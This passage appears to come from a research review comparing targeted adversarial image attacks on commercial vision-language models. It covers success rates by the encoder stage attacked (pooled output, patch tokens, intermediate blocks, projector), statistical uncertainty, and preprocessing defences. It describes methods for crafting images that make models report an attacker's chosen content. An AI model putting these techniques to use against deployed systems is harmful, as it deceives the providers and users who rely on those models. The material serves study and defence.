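| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.3% | 58.1% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 50.6% | 34.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 52.5% | 34.0% | 77.6% |
| Average | 34.8% | 53.7% | 39.7% | 75.0% |

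The best method uses patch tokens, but M-Attack-V2 beats FOA-Attack by 14 points on average without using them. In August 2026, the same researchers tested five newer models. IAU-FOA succeeded on 56–61% of images against three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% against Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 25–32%, 66.9% and 55.3%, respectively.

Zhao and colleagues report higher rates for their M-Attack-V2, on later models and with a lower threshold for success. It reached 60% on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the same three models, M-Attack reached 40%, 40% and 85%, and FOA-Attack reached 44%, 45% and 87%. AttackVLM, which matches whole images at the pooled output, never got above 3%.

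VCP-Attack pulls the image's features towards reference pictures of the target and away from pictures resembling the original. It averaged 75.3% on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 55.8% for M-Attack and 53.5% for FOA-Attack. By default it uses eight surrogate models, more than either of the other attacks.

### Intermediate blocks

Wang and colleagues added SGHA-Attack's losses to M-Attack and compared the combination's targeted success rate with that of M-Attack alone, using three CLIP encoders as surrogates.

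| Victim | Budget and steps | M-Attack | M-Attack with SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8/255, 100 steps | 4% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 8/255, 100 steps | 3% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8/255, 100 steps | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 16/255, 300 steps | 47% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 16/255, 300 steps | 45% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16/255, 300 steps | 7% | 26% |

On GPT-4o, the combination mainly improved targeted success, which rose by 32 points at the larger budget. M-Attack alone already made 87% of the answers wrong at that budget, and the combination raised this to 97%.

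Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report the largest gains so far for losses at several depths. Their O-Attack takes the class token after each of several consecutive late blocks, passes it through the encoder's own final projection and compares it with text vectors treated in the same way. They chose late blocks after finding that the final blocks of CLIP and InternVL-3.5, an open victim model, resemble each other less than some of the late blocks before them do. Against ten commercial frontier models, O-Attack succeeded on 77.1% of images on average, compared with 44.0% for FOA-Attack and 36.2% for M-Attack with the same three CLIP surrogates. Success rose from 29.1% with M-Attack to 77.2% with O-Attack on GPT-5.4, from 42.8% to 81.6% on Claude 4.6, and from 38.2% to 80.9% on Gemini 3.1.

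O-Attack differs from M-Attack in the depth it attacks and in several other ways. It uses sets of captions written by GPT, randomly switches off parts of the surrogate models during the attack, and penalises images that match the target well on some surrogates but poorly on others.

### Projector

Cao and colleagues tested the question-answering version of IPGA, which uses only the Q-Former losses. The commercial models answered every question correctly on the clean photographs. IPGA made GPT-4 give the chosen false answer on 15.0% of images, compared with 8.0–10.4% for three methods that attack the encoder's output. On Gemini 2.5, the rate was 10.6%, compared with 5.4–6.2% for those methods. Adding the penalty that protects unrelated content raised IPGA's rate to 16.6% on GPT-4 but lowered it to 8.2% on Gemini 2.5.

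These rates look low next to the others, but the attack had half the budget used in most of those tests, and a general resemblance to the target did not count as success. IPGA's lead over the best baseline is also small for a test of this size. On GPT-4 it was 4.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

None of these studies reports a separate test of a loss on the language model's hidden states or answers.

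### Why these rates do not rank the stages

Published success rates for M-Attack on GPT-4o include 95% from its developers, 73% from an ablation in the FOA-Attack paper, and 47% from Wang and colleagues. All three tests attacked the pooled output, so differences this large must come from something other than the stage attacked.

Part of the difference probably comes from how each study defines success. On the judging scale in the IAU-FOA paper, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means that two descriptions are related but not highly similar, so a threshold of 0.3 counts such answers as successes but a threshold of 0.5 doesn't. Zhao and colleagues also check each answer against keywords that people chose for the target picture. M-Attack-V2 succeeds on GPT-6 Astra 60% of the time by the judge's similarity rating. By keywords, it succeeds 69% of the time if an answer must match a quarter of them, 50%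 if it must match half and 20% if it must match all.

The choice of surrogates can matter even more. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with different pairs of surrogates and left the loss on the pooled output:

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
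| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

Attack success on Claude 3.7 ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the pair used, a wider range than in any comparison of attack stages on a commercial model. The best pair for Claude was the worst for GPT-4o and Gemini. Adding DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B to the usual four CLIP encoders also raised M-Attack-V2's success from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol.

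The number and size of the steps also affect how often an attack succeeds. Going from 100 to 300 steps raised IAU-FOA's average success on six commercial models from 69.5% to 85.5%, but going to 400 lowered it to 82.5%. M-Attack's success on Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 46% to 87% when each step changed a pixel by up to one brightness level instead of a quarter of one. A study that gives every method the same number of steps may therefore favour the method that converges fastest.

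Transfer also depends heavily on parts of the attack other than the stage it targets, as SGHA-Attack shows. When Zhao and colleagues ran it with three CLIP encoders, a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 300 steps, it succeeded on only 1–3% of images against GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They used its original objective, apparently without M-Attack's crops. They also replaced the generated pictures with the target picture itself, because Wang and colleagues hadn't released the generated ones.

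The missing crops may not explain the whole drop from 26–79%, because the victim models were also newer. But the models' age is unlikely to be the main cause, since M-Attack reached 40–85% on the same three models. AttackVLM, which also lacks crops, failed in the same test. Matching a target at three depths evidently doesn't make up for comparing whole images, and SGHA-Attack's good results on commercial models come from a combination of the two methods.

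### How much could be chance?

For a success rate p measured on 100 images, a rough 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / 100 )

SGHA-Attack's 79% on GPT-4o has a margin of 8 points, so the interval runs from 71% to 87%. M-Attack's 47% has a margin of about 10 points, giving 37–57%. The difference of 32 points has a margin of about 13, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The same is true of the differences on Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 at 16/255. At 8/255, only the difference on GPT-4o is clear. (Both attacks probably used the same images, and a paired analysis could give narrower intervals for the differences.)

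The formula covers only the random variation from drawing 100 images, and a particular set of 100 can be unusually easy. In the IAU-FOA paper, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% over six commercial models with 1,000 pairs and 85.5% with 100 pairs. M-Attack-V2 averaged 53.7% and 63.8%, and MPCAttack 58.9% and 69.0%. All three did about ten points better on the smaller set, so its pairs were probably easier. Averaging over six models doesn't remove this effect when all six are tested on the same 100 pairs.

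Repeated tests can also give different results. Zhao and colleagues report three success rates for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna under what appear to be the same settings: 58% in the ablation, 72% in the step-size test and 76% in the main comparison. They queried the newer models with default sampling, so the same image can get different answers. If two methods differ by five or ten points in one test of 100 images, their ranking may well reverse in the next.

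### Comparisons that change little besides the loss

The IAU-FOA ablation comes closest to isolating the effect of where the loss is applied. It removes the patch-token loss but keeps the same pooled-output loss, surrogates, steps, image pairs and judge.

| Victim | Pooled output only | Pooled output and patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 89% |
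| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68% | 85% |

Patch tokens helped on all six models, by 16 points on average. The researchers had tuned the full method on the same commercial models with sets of 100 pairs, which could have given it an advantage. But tuning can explain only part of the gain, because even with the worst number of clusters they tried, the method averaged 79.3%, 10 points above the version without patch tokens.

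The ablation supports adding patch tokens to the pooled output. It doesn't show that patch tokens alone are better, because no version used only the patch-token loss. Removing the random changes in brightness and colour lowered average success by 18 points, slightly more than removing the patch tokens did. Weighting the surrogates equally lowered it by 5.5 points.

FOA-Attack and M-Attack are also fairly similar. In the test with 1,000 pairs, FOA-Attack was ahead by 3–8 points on all six commercial models. However, it not only adds patch tokens but also adjusts the weights of the surrogates during the attack. If this adjustment helps FOA-Attack about as much as it helps IAU-FOA, it could account for most of the lead. The lead was less consistent in Zhao and colleagues' test, where FOA-Attack was 2–5 points ahead on three models but 2 points behind on GPT-6 Luna.

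The closest test of attacking intermediate blocks compares M-Attack with and without SGHA-Attack's losses. Adding the losses produced a 32-point gain on GPT-4o with the same budget, number of steps and number of surrogates. But the losses also introduced a target sentence and several target pictures, which can each help even when the attack uses only the final output. Huang and colleagues found this for the sentence on GPT-4o, and Wang and colleagues found it for the pictures on open models. Wang and colleagues did not repeat their ablation on commercial models, so it is unclear how much of the gain on GPT-4o comes from attacking intermediate blocks.

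IPGA attacks a different stage from the baselines and also uses a different kind of loss, so its lead over them on GPT-4 and Gemini may not be due to the stage alone.

### Compression and purification

A provider could try to remove the perturbation by processing images before its model receives them. The IAU-FOA paper tested six such defences on the same 100 pairs and averaged the results over six commercial models. One of the defences, ComDefend, compresses and reconstructs the image with a neural network, and another, DISCO, uses a network trained to restore clean pixels.

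| Defence | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 80.3% |
| Colour depth reduced to 4 bits | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 34.3% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 58.7% |

IAU-FOA kept 69% of its original success under DISCO, and M-Attack-V2 kept 47%. This fits the idea that a loss on patch tokens produces image changes that survive defences better, but the gap could also arise because IAU-FOA, unlike M-Attack-V2, is also optimised on images with altered brightness and colour. The paper didn't test the version without patch tokens against these defences. A simple median filter reduced success more than JPEG compression did, and almost as much as DISCO did on IAU-FOA's images.

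Wang and colleagues tested defences only on open models. Comparing SGHA-Attack with MF-ii in those tests gives some indication of what depth contributes. On LLaVA, reducing the colour depth to 4 bits lowered SGHA-Attack's targeted success from 96.4% to 76.4% and MF-ii's from 61.0% to 30.3%. The rates were 18.0% and 4.4% after ComDefend, and 11.9% and 2.6% after DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model.

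SGHA-Attack thus kept a larger share of its success under every defence, though this doesn't necessarily mean that intermediate features are harder to remove. An attack that succeeds on 96% of images probably matches the target more closely than necessary on many of them, so a defence can weaken the match somewhat without changing the model's answers.

Attacking the projector gave almost no advantage under the strongest defence, DiffPure. On five open models, IPGA with its content penalty succeeded on 6–10% of images, only one to two percentage points more than MF-ii. When Cao and colleagues used a weaker defence, reducing the colour depth, IPGA succeeded on 81.9% of images against BLIP-2, compared with 55.2% for MF-ii.

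JPEG compression weakened attacks much less in the commercial tests than on open models. IAU-FOA dropped by about five points, whereas SGHA-Attack dropped by 58 on LLaVA at the same JPEG quality. IAU-FOA used twice the budget, five surrogates and random changes to the input, and its images had to mislead encoders that weren't used to make them. Perturbations that can do this may depend less on the faint patterns that compression removes. If so, the fragility of attacks in encoder-matched tests is a poor guide to how well compression would protect a commercial model.

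### The newest models tested

Zhao and colleagues attacked the most recent models: Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In their test of step sizes, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on all 100 images against Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The GPT-6 models were harder to attack, especially at smaller perturbation budgets. Against them, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44–51% of images at 8/255, and no attack succeeded on more than 20% at 4/255.

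Newer models aren't always harder to attack. M-Attack-V2's success rate fell from 99% on GPT-4o to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge was GPT-4o in the older tests and GPT-6.1 Sol in the newer ones, but a stricter or more lenient judge can't easily explain why one rate fell and the other rose.

More reasoning before the answer doesn't seem to protect models much. M-Attack-V2 reached a 98% success rate on OpenAI's o3, which can reason over images. o3 sometimes detected suspicious marks in a picture but still described the attacker's target. Nie and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reliably protect against O-Attack and could make the attack more effective.

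Fewer tests compare stages on the newest models. FOA-Attack is the only patch-token method in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and SGHA-Attack, without crops, is the only one that uses intermediate blocks. The newest models in IAU-FOA's published tests are GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the newest in IPGA's commercial tests are GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released models that none of these tests cover.
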